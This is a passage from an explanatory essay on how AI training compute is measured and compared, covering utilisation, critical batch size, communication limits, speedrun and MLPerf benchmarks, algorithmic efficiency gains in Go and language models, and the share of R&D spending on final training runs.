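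The number format also affects the estimate, because a chip's peak speed differs between formats. MedBERT, a medical language model, was trained for a week on a single GPU, but its developers did not report the format. Epoch AI says that the choice of format alone could change the compute estimate by a factor of four.

Operations are also an incomplete measure of the hardware a developer needs. With the same chips and number of operations, a run at 25% utilisation takes twice as many chip-hours as one at 50%. Epoch AI cites a utilisation of about 25% for GPT-3 and 56.5% for Google's LaMDA, a language model from 2022. Anyone converting FLOP back into hours or dollars therefore has to estimate utilisation again.

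Some published compute estimates are much less certain than others. Epoch AI labels an estimate "confident" if it is 90% sure that the true value is within a factor of three, "likely" if within a factor of ten, and "speculative" if within a factor of 31. Its GPT-4 estimate is speculative because it relies on secondhand reports of the hardware and training time. For some models, Epoch AI infers the compute from benchmark scores. It warns against using those estimates to study how compute affects benchmark scores, since the reasoning would be circular.

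A single total also does not distinguish generating data from learning from it. Choosing self-play moves needs only forward passes, which AlphaZero could run on thousands of separate chips designed for inference. Updating the weights also needs backward passes, and the chips involved must keep one shared set of weights up to date. A laboratory with plenty of inference chips could therefore run AlphaZero's self-play long before it could train a language model with the same number of operations.

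This distinction is becoming important for language models too. Their early training mostly uses existing text, so nearly all the operations go into learning. In later training, many models also generate answers and learn from the ones that score well, much as AlphaZero learned from its own games. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, used about 20% of the training compute for its reasoning model R1 on this later stage, which a figure covering only early training would leave out.

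## How far more hardware can shorten a training run

A developer can often cut training time just by adding chips, without improving the method or reducing the computation. In *Accurate, Large Minibatch SGD*, Goyal, Dollár and colleagues (2017) trained the same image classifier, ResNet-50, on 8 GPUs and then on 256 GPUs of the same type. The network learned to sort photographs into 1,000 categories from ImageNet, a set of 1.28 million labelled images. Both runs went through the set 90 times.

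| | 8 GPUs | 256 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Training time | 29 hours | 1 hour |
| GPU-hours | 232 | 256 |
| Images per weight update | 256 | 8,192 |
| Weight updates | about 450,000 | about 14,000 |
| Error rate on new images | 23.60% | 23.74% |

The two networks were equally accurate, to within the normal variation between runs. The one-hour run was 29 times faster but used about 10% more GPU time. Five months later, *Extremely Large Minibatch SGD* (Akiba and Suzuki, 2017) cut the time to 15 minutes with 1,024 GPUs of the same model. This used the same 256 GPU-hours as the one-hour run, but the resulting network was about 1.4 percentage points less accurate.

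### How chips share the work

Both teams used data parallelism, in which every chip works on different examples:

1. Each chip holds a full copy of the network, with identical weights.
2. The program divides a batch of examples among the chips. In the 256-GPU run, each GPU got 32 images.
3. Each chip runs its examples forward and backward through the network to calculate a gradient, which gives the effect of a small change in each weight on the error.
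4. The chips exchange their gradients and average them.
5. Each chip uses the average to make the same update to its copy, and the next batch begins.

With more chips, each update can use more examples in about the same time. Goyal and colleagues found that making the batch 44 times larger in this way increased the time per update by only 12%. Training on a fixed number of examples then takes fewer updates and finishes sooner.

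Getting the same accuracy from fewer updates required tuning the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights. Goyal and colleagues raised it in proportion to the batch size. When they left it at its old value, the error rate with batches of 8,192 images was 41.67%. Raising it 32-fold from the start reduced the error to 24.84%. Large updates are unstable early on, when the network is changing quickly, so they began at the old learning rate and increased it gradually over the first five passes through the images, which gave the 23.74% in the table. The same method worked less well with batches larger than 8,192, and the error rose to 24.79% at about 16,000.

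### The critical batch size

The averaging in step 4 estimates the gradient over all the data from one batch, and larger batches stop helping once that estimate is almost exact. Doubling a small batch makes the estimate less noisy and each update considerably more useful, but doubling a very large batch doubles the work for little benefit.

McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, describe the trade-off with a relation that can be written as two formulas:

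S = S_min × (1 + B_crit / B)

E = E_min × (1 + B / B_crit)

- B is the batch size, the number of examples per update.
- S is the number of updates needed to reach a chosen level of performance.
- E is the number of examples processed along the way, equal to B × S.
- S_min is the smallest possible number of updates, which a run approaches with enormous batches.
- E_min is the smallest possible number of examples, which a run approaches with tiny batches.
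- B_crit is the critical batch size, equal to E_min / S_min. A run at this size needs twice the minimum number of updates and twice the minimum number of examples.

If a developer adds chips in proportion to the batch size, the number of updates (S) determines the training time and the number of examples processed (E) determines the compute. For example, a network might have a critical batch size of 15,000 images and need at least 10,000 updates. Each update might take 0.36 seconds, with each chip handling 30 images at a time.

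| Batch size | Chips | Updates | Training time | Chip-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 50 | 110,000 | 11 hours | 550 |
| 15,000 | 500 | 20,000 | 2 hours | 1,000 |
| 150,000 | 5,000 | 11,000 | 1.1 hours | 5,500 |

Going from 50 chips to 500 saves nine hours and uses 450 more chip-hours, or 50 for each hour saved. Going from 500 to 5,000 saves only 54 minutes and uses 4,500 more chip-hours, or 5,000 for each hour saved. No number of chips can bring the run below one hour, because the 10,000 updates have to happen one after another.

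The critical batch size varies enormously between tasks. McCandlish and colleagues measured these averages over whole training runs:

| Task | Critical batch size |
|---|---|
| Recognising handwritten digits (MNIST) | 200 images |
| Classifying photographs (ImageNet) | 15,000 images |
| Predicting text (Billion Word) | 100,000 tokens |
| Atari games | 400–8,000 frames |
| Dota 2, one against one | 3 million frames |

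They attribute the differences to how varied the data is. If examples differ a lot in how they would change the weights, the average over a small batch is unreliable, so a larger batch helps. They measure this variation with the "gradient noise scale". In its simple form, this is the total variance of the gradient between examples divided by the gradient's squared length. It predicts the critical batch size to within about a factor of ten. Both quantities grow during training, as the model finishes learning what is easy. For ImageNet, the critical batch size was only 1,000 at the start.

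These values depend on the training technique as well as the task. With a critical batch size of 15,000, the formula implies that training with batches of 8,192 should take about 50% more images than training with batches of 256, but Goyal and colleagues made this increase without needing more images. McCandlish and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers had trained on ImageNet with batches of up to 64,000, using techniques that McCandlish's team had not tried.

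For language models, the critical batch size seems to depend mainly on the amount of training text. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* cites a 2024 result by Zhang and colleagues that it is 17.75 × D^0.47 tokens, where D is the number of training tokens. For GPT-3's 300 billion tokens, this gives 4.4 million, close to the 4 million that Epoch AI reports OpenAI used. Ten times as much text allows a batch only about three times as large, so bigger runs need more updates in sequence.

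This law may also put the limit on batch size too low for newer methods. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) uses the same exponent with a slightly larger multiplier, 22.91, which raises the limit for a run of 10.4 billion tokens from roughly 0.9 million tokens to 1.2 million. But *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026), which tests a different way of updating the weights, reports almost no loss of quality in a run of that length with batches of up to 2 million tokens.

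### Why self-play splits so well

Self-play is unusually easy to spread over many chips because the games are independent, and each chip needs only a new copy of the weights from time to time. This let AlphaZero use 5,000 TPUs. OpenAI's Dota 2 system ran tens of thousands of games at once and learned from batches of more than a million frames. McCandlish and colleagues found that the noise scale for Dota was about a thousand times that of Atari, while the number of updates was larger by a much smaller factor. They suggest that much of the extra compute for harder tasks may therefore run in parallel.

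The updates themselves are harder to speed up. AlphaZero made 700,000 of them in nine hours, about 22 per second, and each one started from the weights the previous one had produced. Ten times as many game-playing chips would have supplied games up to ten times faster, but the run would still have needed the same number of sequential updates unless DeepMind had also increased the batch size.

Physical trials add a delay that faster computers can't remove. A laboratory can buy more robots and let them practise at the same time, much as AlphaZero played many games at once. But if a biologist needs the result of each week-long experiment to design the next, twenty rounds take twenty weeks, however much equipment is available. A system that had to learn this way could not improve as much in four hours as AlphaZero did, even if its network needed very little compute.

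### Communication between chips

In data parallelism, the chips have to exchange gradients at every update. ResNet-50 has about 25 million weights, so its gradients take up 100 megabytes, and each update moves roughly twice that across the network. Goyal and colleagues hid most of the delay by sending the gradients for one layer while the GPUs were still calculating those for the next.

Training large language models requires much more communication between chips, because the models are too big for one chip and developers also divide the network itself. They can place successive layers on different chips or split the arithmetic within a layer. Splitting a layer requires chips to exchange results after every one or two matrix multiplications, many times per update.

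Bandwidth, the amount of data a connection can carry per second, and latency, the minimum delay before even the smallest result arrives, then become important. Bandwidth becomes a problem as developers split the work into smaller pieces, because the arithmetic shrinks faster than the data. Multiplying two square matrices with d rows takes about 2d³ operations but moves only about 3d² numbers, so halving d cuts the arithmetic eightfold and the data fourfold. On NVIDIA's H100, a GPU used for many large models, the chip's own memory can't supply data fast enough to keep the arithmetic units busy when the matrices have fewer than about 900 rows.

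Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, estimated that these problems begin to reduce utilisation substantially at about 2 × 10^28 FLOP for a three-month run on H100s. Beyond that, extra chips still help, but each one contributes less. At about 2 × 10^31 FLOP, they estimated, latency makes a three-month run impossible on any number of chips.

Epoch AI's version of the latency calculation goes roughly as follows:

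1. A network with 120 blocks of layers, each with two matrix multiplications, has to do 480 multiplications in sequence per update, counting the forward and backward passes. At 9 microseconds each, an update takes at least 4.3 milliseconds.
2. Three months allow about 1.8 billion such updates.
3. With 4 million tokens per update, the run can process 7.3 × 10^15 tokens.
4. At 20 tokens per weight, a standard estimate of the best balance, the network can have about 370 trillion weights.
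5. Training compute is 6 × weights × tokens, or about 1.6 × 10^31 FLOP, which Epoch AI rounds to 2 × 10^31.

A longer run allows both more tokens and a larger network, so the compute limit grows with the square of the training time. On Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's assumptions, more hardware could shorten a run the size of Grok 3's (3.5 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days) to about 12 days without much loss of utilisation, but never to less than about 10 hours. These times could easily be wrong by a factor of three to ten, because the compute limits behind them are uncertain by one or two orders of magnitude.

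The estimates are especially sensitive to how fast the critical batch size grows as models get larger. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assumed that it grows slowly. Using the faster growth that Zhang and colleagues found, Epoch AI estimated that utilisation would fall at about 3 × 10^30 FLOP instead of 2 × 10^28. An even more favourable law, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, would raise that to 3 × 10^33, but Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider it rather optimistic. Better hardware would help less, unless latency and bandwidth both improved greatly together. The model also ignores chip failures, so all of these limits are somewhat too high.

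If compute keeps growing 4.2-fold per year from Grok 3's level, the largest runs will reach 2 × 10^28 FLOP around the end of 2027. The revised limit is so high that developers may run out of money before reaching it. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculate that a run of 10^30 FLOP would have cost more than a trillion dollars at 2024 rental prices.

### Can operations on different machines be added up?

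Some critics object that adding up FLOP across many machines is meaningless because the total ignores communication between them. A thousand slow computers may together have ten times the peak speed of one fast computer and still take longer to finish a job whose steps must happen in order.

Because GPUs lose time communicating, a forecaster can't add up their peak speeds and assume that a hundred thousand scattered around the world could do the same training as a hundred thousand in one data centre. Training compute, however, counts only the operations a run performed, and the utilisation factor already allows for time lost to communication. Goyal and colleagues kept about 90% of the ideal speed when they went from 8 GPUs to 256, so communication made little difference to their total.

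The objection does identify two limits of a FLOP total. The total doesn't indicate whether another group's machines are connected well enough to repeat the run in a reasonable time. It also counts operations that achieved very little the same as any others. In the example, the run with 5,000 chips used ten times as many operations as the run with 50 chips and reached the same performance.

### When training time is a fair measure

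Training time is a fair measure of progress when the hardware and the target stay fixed. The NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition, fixes both. Contestants race to train a small language model on eight H100 GPUs until its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts new text, falls to 3.28. The competition started from a program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that reproduced the smallest version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model.

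| Date | Record |
|---|---|
| May 2024 | 45 minutes |
| January 2025 | about 3 minutes |
| Autumn 2025 | 2 minutes 20 seconds |
| March 2026 | 85.56 seconds |
| June 2026 | 77.34 seconds |

*How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* covers the early history. Wang (2026) reports the June record, credits it to the company Recursive and describes the work as "AI-for-AI". The record time has fallen 35-fold, and so has the GPU time, because every run used eight GPUs.

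Better methods produced this improvement. In April, METR (2026) classified the 77 records set by March and found that ideas taken directly from existing papers and software accounted for a factor of 6.7, substantial adaptations for 3.0, and new inventions for 1.6. One of the inventions, a method of updating weights called Muon, later helped train much larger models such as Kimi K2. The LessWrong post *measuring the dark energy of ai progress* estimates that almost all of the speed-up came from doing fewer operations, and that doing them faster contributed a factor of only about 1.1.

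Small differences in time are still hard to interpret. In July, METR (2026) had several AI models try to improve the March record and found that its own machines ran the original code slightly slower than the official time. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but the gains disappeared when METR timed their final code again. The latest official improvement, from 79.7 to 77.34 seconds, is only 3%, so it is meaningful only as an average over many runs. The speedrun also covers a single small model, and some of its tricks may not work on larger ones.

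MLPerf Training, an industry benchmark run by the consortium MLCommons, fixes the target but lets entrants choose their hardware. According to MLCommons, the June 2026 round covered 95 different systems with 13 kinds of accelerator. For one task, based on the language model Llama 3.1 8B, Wccftech lists times for different numbers of the same NVIDIA chip, the GB200:

| GB200 chips | Time | Chip-hours |
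|---|---|---|
| 8 | 82.2 minutes | 11 |
| 64 | 16.5 minutes | 18 |
| 1,024 | 4.5 minutes | 76 |

The 1,024-chip entry is 18 times as fast as the 8-chip entry and uses seven times as many chip-hours. As in the batch-size example, each further minute saved takes more computing. Going from 8 chips to 64 takes about 0.1 extra chip-hours for every minute saved, and going from 64 to 1,024 takes almost 5. Differences in software may also explain part of the speedup. Someone who saw only "82 minutes" and "4.5 minutes" could easily mistake the difference for progress in training methods, and the table of fastest times on NVIDIA's *MLPerf Benchmarks* page gives no chip counts.

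The benchmark's quality target also needs checking. NVIDIA's *Fastest, Largest, Strongest* reports that Microsoft Azure trained Llama 3.1 405B to that target in 7.07 minutes on 8,192 GPUs, which is about 965 GPU-hours. According to Epoch AI, the model was originally trained on around 16,000 GPUs for about two months, which is roughly 23 million GPU-hours. Newer chips can't explain a gap of more than 20,000-fold, so the benchmark run covers only a tiny part of the training needed to build the model.

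In a comparison quoted by Willison (2026), OpenAI trained the largest version of GPT-2 in 168 hours on 32 TPUs in 2019. In January 2026, a model trained with a program called nanochat scored slightly higher after 3.04 hours on eight H100s. Training time fell 55-fold, chip-hours about 220-fold and cost about 600-fold, from $43,000 to $73. The 55-fold figure understates the improvement because the later run used a quarter as many chips. All three figures reflect both better methods and better chips.

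## Correcting for better algorithms

Two training runs can perform the same number of operations and produce very different systems because one uses a better method. Researchers could achieve more with a FLOP in 2019 than in 2012. In its post *AI and Efficiency*, OpenAI compares correcting for this to adjusting dollars for inflation.

Algorithmic efficiency is how little compute it takes to reach a fixed level of performance. To measure a gain, one holds the performance constant and compares two methods:

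efficiency gain = compute the old method needs / compute the new method needs

Effective compute combines this gain with the size of the run:

effective compute = physical compute × efficiency gain since a reference year

Suppose reaching a certain test score took 10^22 FLOP in 2022 and 2.5 × 10^21 in 2024, a fourfold efficiency gain. If the largest runs grew from 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP over the same two years, physical compute rose tenfold and effective compute rose 40-fold. The largest 2024 run should do about as well as a run of 4 × 10^25 FLOP using 2022 methods. Many estimates also count better training data as part of the efficiency gain, since it too reduces the compute needed.

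### From AlphaGo Zero to KataGo

Go is a useful test case because several teams trained programs by the same basic method. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) estimates that AlphaZero, one year after AlphaGo Zero, reached the same level with one-eighth of the compute.

By the operation counts given earlier, AlphaZero's Go run used about an eighth of the compute of AlphaGo Zero's 40-day run, but AlphaZero beat the version trained for three days. Relative to that version, the reduction in compute was probably threefold at most, because AlphaZero had already used about 10^22 operations when it overtook the weaker AlphaGo Lee. The one-year gap is also doubtful, because DeepMind announced the two programs two months apart and only AlphaZero's later journal article fits a gap of a year.

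Facebook's researchers then rebuilt the method and released their code. In *ELF OpenGo*, Tian, Ma and colleagues (2019) describe training a model for 16 days on 2,000 NVIDIA V100 GPUs. The model became superhuman after 9 days. An earlier prototype had won all 20 games against four leading professionals, and the final model was about 150 Elo points stronger than the prototype. DeepMind had left several settings unspecified, so the team had to choose its own. The team used 1,600 simulations per move during training, as AlphaGo Zero had, while AlphaZero used 800.

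KataGo, an open-source program by David Wu of the trading firm Jane Street, surpassed ELF OpenGo with far less hardware. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) reports that KataGo trained for 19 days on at most 28 V100 GPUs. It won between 60% and 64% of the games in each of three 400-game matches against ELF OpenGo.

| | AlphaZero (Go) | ELF OpenGo | KataGo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training time | 34 hours | about 13.5 days to the final model | 19 days |
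| Training chips | 5,064 TPUs | about 2,000 V100 GPUs | up to 28 V100 GPUs |
| Accelerator-hours | 172,000 | 648,000 | 12,300 |
| Training games | 21 million | about 20 million | 4.2 million |

KataGo trained for 13 times as long as AlphaZero but used a fourteenth of the accelerator-hours. A forecaster who judged the three programs' efficiency by training time would rank KataGo last, although it was the most efficient.

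The comparison with ELF OpenGo is more reliable because both programs trained on the same type of GPU. KataGo used about 53 times fewer GPU-hours. Wu also compared the number of network evaluations during self-play, giving larger networks more weight, and again found a reduction of about 50-fold. The reduction relative to AlphaZero is harder to establish because DeepMind did not release the program, so Wu could not play against it, and TPU-hours cannot be compared directly with V100-hours. ELF OpenGo ran twice as many simulations per move as AlphaZero over a similar number of games, so if those two programs were equally strong, a reasonable guess is that KataGo used about 25 times less compute than AlphaZero.

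### Where KataGo's savings came from

Wu tested KataGo's changes by ablation, repeating a training run with one component removed. Each ablation run lasted about two days. The factors below show how much longer training took to reach the same Elo rating without that component.

| Component | What it does | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership and score targets | The network also learns to predict who will own each point on the board, and the final margin | 1.65 |
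| Global pooling | Layers that look at small patches also receive a summary of the whole board | 1.60 |
| Go-specific inputs and shortcuts | The network receives ready-made facts, such as which stones are close to capture | 1.55 |
| Varying search length | The program searches a quarter of its moves deeply and the rest quickly | 1.37 |
| Opponent's reply | The network also learns to predict the next move by the other side | 1.30 |
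| Forced exploration with pruning | The search has to try some unlikely moves, but the bad ones are left out of the training target | 1.25 |

The ownership targets help because predicting the owner of each point indicates where on the board the network went wrong, which a bare win or loss does not.

AlphaZero's method needs many games to learn to predict winners, because each game has only one result, and short searches produce games faster. But it needs longer searches to learn to choose moves, because a short search rarely improves on the network's initial prediction. KataGo resolved this conflict by varying the search length. After its first two days of training, it ran up to 1,000 simulations on a random quarter of its moves and up to 200 on the rest, and trained only on the moves with longer searches. That averages at most 400 simulations per move, a quarter of ELF OpenGo's number.

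The six factors multiply to 9.1. The two that depend on knowledge of Go contribute a factor of 2.6, and the four general ones a factor of 3.6. A factor of about 5.5 remains unexplained. Wu suspects that the short test runs understate the gains, because several of the changes had little effect early in training and more later. KataGo also began with a small network and enlarged it in stages, which none of the ablations tested. By Wu's compute formula, one evaluation of the first network took about 1/24 as much arithmetic as one evaluation of the last, and KataGo did not switch to the full-sized network until day 7.5.

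Even the general techniques may save less elsewhere. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) points out that long Go games and chess positions may require different splits of compute between playing and searching.

### AutoGo and the trouble with accelerator-hours

The robotics researcher Eric Jang, in *AutoGo*, describes a Go program built in 2026 with Anthropic's Claude running the experiments. Its best version wins 77% of its games against a recent KataGo network. In the podcast episode *Eric Jang*, Jang says that a few thousand dollars of rented compute can now do what once took a DeepMind team and millions of dollars. The developer's own comparison gives these totals:

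| Program | Accelerator-hours | Training chips |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero (2017) | 464,000 | TPUs, number estimated |
| KataGo (2019) | 12,000 | V100 GPUs |
| AutoGo (2026) | about 3,000 (preliminary) | RTX 6000 Ada and RTX PRO 6000 GPUs |

Ignoring the last column would lead to the mistaken conclusion that Go algorithms improved 155-fold. The AlphaGo Zero figure matches Dan Huang's estimate for the three-day run, which was probably about four times too high. Correcting it reduces the total to about 115,000 hours and KataGo's advantage from 39-fold to about ninefold.

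AutoGo's GPUs are also several years newer than KataGo's. If the newer GPUs did four times as much work per hour, AutoGo used as many operations as KataGo, and the whole difference between 12,000 and 3,000 hours came from the faster chips.

However, AutoGo faced a much stronger opponent than the KataGo in the table. The 12,000 GPU-hours cover only KataGo's first training run. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) puts that run at 513 GPU-days and the training of the networks available by 2022 at more than 15,000 GPU-days (360,000 GPU-hours). AutoGo beat an even later release, winning 80 of 104 games.

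It therefore matters whether AutoGo learned from KataGo's games or its network, which the public record does not settle. The developer's comparison marks AlphaGo Zero and KataGo as trained from scratch, but not AutoGo. The match took place on 6 April, while the self-play-only experiment in Jang's code is dated 26 April, so the winning version probably had another source of training games. If KataGo supplied them, the 3,000 hours exclude most of the compute behind the result. Until this is clear, AutoGo is better evidence that a strong Go program has become cheap to build than of any particular gain in algorithmic efficiency.

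### The 44-fold gain in image recognition

Hernandez and Brown measured their main result in operations, which avoids the problem of comparing chips. They took image classifiers published between 2012 and 2019, retrained most of them from public code, and recorded how many operations each needed to match AlexNet's 79.1% accuracy on ImageNet. An answer counted as correct if the right category was among the network's five best guesses.

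The compute needed to train a network to AlexNet's accuracy fell 44-fold, halving about every 16 months. Over the same period, Moore's law would have cut the cost 11-fold. The most efficient network, EfficientNet-b0, needed 22 times fewer passes through the training images than AlexNet and half as many operations per pass.

The exact factor depends on details of the comparison. AlexNet came within 0.3 percentage points of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes, and if its developers had stopped there, the gain would have been 30-fold. The result also covers only a level of performance that someone had already reached, so it leaves out AlexNet's own advance in making that level feasible. Hernandez and Brown think that advance was probably larger.

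Training efficiency improved at different rates on other tasks. In English-to-French translation, the Transformer matched a three-year-old system with 61 times less compute. OpenAI also reports that a rerun of OpenAI Five needed five times less compute than the original.

Hernandez and Brown multiplied the 25-fold efficiency gain in image recognition between 2012 and 2018 by the 300,000-fold growth in compute for the largest training runs, and estimated that effective compute rose 7.5-million-fold over that period. They call this estimate speculative. The largest run in that trend was AlphaGo Zero, so they applied an efficiency gain from classifying photographs to a system that plays Go.

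### Estimates for language models

Language models are harder to study this way because few research groups can afford to retrain the large ones. Most estimates instead come from fitting a statistical model to published results. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), the best-known example, found that the compute needed for a given level of performance fell about threefold per year, which compounds to a 22,000-fold gain from 2012 to 2023.

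Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used benchmark scores:

1. They placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale, so that a model's expected score depends on its capability minus the benchmark's difficulty.
2. They looked at families of Llama models, which Meta trained with the same recipe at different sizes. Capability rose by 0.168 units for each increase of one in the natural logarithm of compute.
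3. Among leading models, the capability expected at a fixed amount of compute rose by 0.297 units per year.
4. The yearly efficiency gain is therefore e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

The second step is the weak point because its result depends heavily on which models are used. Using Llama 2 alone gives a gain of 4 per year, using Llama 3.1 alone gives 20, and the full range is 1 to 50.

*Pretraining progress is mostly data*, an experimental study from September 2026, trained small models using different combinations of model designs and public text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025, then compared their scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10^19 FLOP, newer data gave a 12-fold gain and newer designs a 3.7-fold gain. Together they gave a gain of 1.57-fold per year, or about 15-fold over six years. This is about a third of the 44-fold gain expected from multiplying the two,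 so multiplying separately measured improvements can overstate their combined effect.

| Source | Method | Gain per year | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Statistical fit to past models | 3× | 1.5–64× (95%) |
| Ho and colleagues | Combined benchmark scale | 6× | 1–50× (across model families) |
| *Pretraining progress is mostly data* | New training runs, up to 10^19 FLOP | 1.57× | 1.49–1.65× (one standard deviation) |
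| Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* | Judgement from many estimates | 10× | 2–50× (80%) |

The first interval is Epoch AI's updated one. Epoch AI's own figure of 10 is higher than most because Epoch AI tries to include later training stages, such as the training of reasoning models, for which there is little public data. The experimental interval is narrow, but it covers only the noise in one set of small runs. It excludes uncertainty about the choice of benchmarks and about what would happen in a run a million times larger.

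Nanochat, the 2026 program that beat GPT-2's score at about 1/600 of the cost, provides a rough check. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) suggests that cheaper hardware contributed a factor of 6, better use of the hardware 2.5, better learning algorithms 5 and better data 8. Together, the algorithms and data account for a 40-fold gain over seven years, or 1.7-fold per year. These factors are guesses, but they give a result close to the experimental one. GPT-2 was also a small model by today's standards.

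### Do the gains appear only at large scale?

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that the most important improvements save far more compute in large runs than in small ones, so there is no single efficiency gain for a given year. This may explain the gap between the experiments on small models and the other estimates.

They trained small Transformers with and without the main innovations of the past decade, and compared them with an LSTM, the kind of network that most language models used before the Transformer. All the changes together gave a gain of only 7.9-fold. But the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with compute. It was 7.9-fold at one level of performance and 29-fold at a more demanding one. Extending the trend to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, they estimated these gains:

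| Change | Gain at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP |
|---|---|
| LSTM to early Transformer | 352× |
| Better balance between model size and amount of text | 3.7× |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6× |
| Total | about 3,360× |

At 10^16 FLOP, they put the total at only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold improvement that Moore's law would give over ten years.

When a new method's advantage grows with compute, scaling up can look like continual invention. Suppose that a new method is 5 times as efficient as the old one at 10^19 FLOP, and that its advantage doubles with every tenfold increase in compute. At 10^22 FLOP it is 40 times as efficient. If developers increase compute 4.2-fold per year, the measured gain rises 1.54-fold per year, even if nobody discovers anything after the first year. The measured rate of progress also depends on which algorithm is used as the reference. Gundlach and colleagues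 calculate that the same series of models improves by 63% per year relative to LSTMs and by 0% relative to ordinary Transformers.

One objection is that the largest models in these experiments had 29 million weights, and Epoch AI notes that the conclusions rest on extending the trend across about five orders of magnitude. Another is that *Algorithmic progress in language models* had tested whether newer methods benefit more from scale and found the effect negligible. However, compute and algorithms improved together over the years that test covers, so their effects are hard to separate statistically.

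Better data is a more serious complication. Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on data and left it out of their total, yet it produced most of the gain in the 2026 experiments, which used small models. The gain from better data may even shrink with scale rather than grow. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* suggests that careful filtering helps small models most, because large ones can also learn from poorer text. Epoch AI adds that models improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, which is hard to explain if scale accounts for nearly all progress.

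I think the claim that some gains from better algorithms grow with scale is well supported, since KataGo's test runs showed the same pattern in Go. But Gundlach and colleagues' estimate that such gains make up 88% of progress depends on a long extrapolation and on leaving out data.

### What this does to a forecast

Forecasts of effective compute usually multiply the growth rate of compute by that of algorithmic efficiency. If compute grows 4.2-fold per year and efficiency 3-fold, effective compute grows 12.6-fold per year, or about 2,000-fold in three years. The efficiency rate is much less certain than the compute rate. Epoch AI's interval for it runs from 2-fold to 50-fold per year, which implies three-year growth in effective compute of about 590-fold to 9 million-fold.

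Efficiency gains may also depend on scale, in which case the growth rates of efficiency and compute are not independent. The table compares two extreme assumptions. In the first, efficiency improves threefold per year regardless of what happens to compute. In the second, efficiency improves only because compute grows, and a 4.2-fold increase in compute produces the same threefold improvement.

| Yearly growth in compute | Effective compute after 3 years, independent gains | Effective compute after 3 years, scale-dependent gains |
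|---|---|---|
| 4.2-fold | 2,000× | 2,000× |
| 2-fold | 216× | 39× |
| None | 27× | 1× |

Both assumptions fit the past, when compute grew steadily, and they give the same forecast if that growth continues. Their forecasts differ if chip shortages, power supply, cost or regulation slow it, so a forecaster who expects a slowdown should not apply the past rate of efficiency improvement unchanged.

The same issue arises if AI agents start discovering better algorithms very quickly. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) illustrates this with an extreme formula, capability = min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. If A and T are both 100, capability is 10,000. Raising A to 1,000 does not raise capability until T rises too, whereas the usual formula, A × T, would give an immediate tenfold increase.

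The paper also gives a reason to doubt that progress would stop so completely. Researchers may have developed methods that suit large runs because they expected compute to keep growing. With a fixed supply of chips, they would have more reason to look for methods that work at the scale they have, and the true value in the table's bottom row would then be between 1 and 27.

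## Adding the experiments, tuning and borrowed models behind the final run

Published compute figures normally cover only the final run, the training run that produced the released model. Development compute is everything a developer's computers did to get there. Besides the final run, it includes:

- trial runs, often small ones, in which researchers compare designs before committing to a large run
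- runs that failed, and runs that produced a model nobody released
- hyperparameter search, which means trying out different values for the settings that people choose before training, such as the learning rate
- synthetic data, which one model generates so that another can learn from it

A developer may also start from a model or data that another group produced. The compute that group used appears in neither the final run nor the developer's own development compute.

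OpenAI acknowledged this limit when it published the 44-fold efficiency gain in image recognition. Some new methods make a network easier to tune, which saves compute during development but not in the final run. Architecture search, in which a program tries out many network designs, can reduce the compute needed for the final run while adding to the compute used in development. EfficientNet-b0, the most efficient network in OpenAI's comparison, came from such a search, and the 44-fold figure leaves out the compute used in that search.

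### Final runs as a share of spending

AI companies rarely disclose how they divide their computing budgets. Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their research and development (R&D) compute spending when they went public in Hong Kong in January 2026. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) compared those totals with the estimated cost of the companies' final runs and added an earlier Epoch AI estimate for OpenAI. The last two rows below are calculated from the shares of spending.

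| | OpenAI | MiniMax | Z.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period of spending | 2024 | October 2024 to September 2025 | July 2024 to June 2025 |
| R&D compute spending | $5 billion | $141 million | $216 million |
| Share spent on final runs | 9.6% | 22.6% | 12.3% |
| Spending on final runs | $480 million | $32 million | $27 million |
| Multiplier from final runs to all R&D compute | 10.4 | 4.4 | 8.1 |

The multiplier is 1 divided by the share. For the two Chinese companies, Denain and Wu worked out the shares as follows:

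1. They took R&D compute spending from the share-listing documents.
2. They matched it with the models each company released one quarter later, because a company pays for training some months before a release.
3. They worked out each model's GPU-hours by applying the hardware method in reverse, then multiplied by the price per GPU-hour. They assumed a price of $1.50 to $3.00 and a utilisation of 15–35% for most training, with lower values for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own scored attempts.
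4. They repeated the calculation 50,000 times with values drawn at random from these ranges.

Denain and Wu give no intervals for the three main shares. Their ranges for price and utilisation alone imply a 90% interval of about a factor of two in either direction, so Z.ai's share could be anywhere from 6% to 25%. MiniMax's share is even less certain because almost half of it comes from the Hailuo family of video models, and Hailuo 02's final run may have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Removing Hailuo's final runs lowers MiniMax's share to 12.2%, with a 90% interval from 6.4% to 23.5%, but this estimate is somewhat too low because the total still includes Hailuo's experiments.

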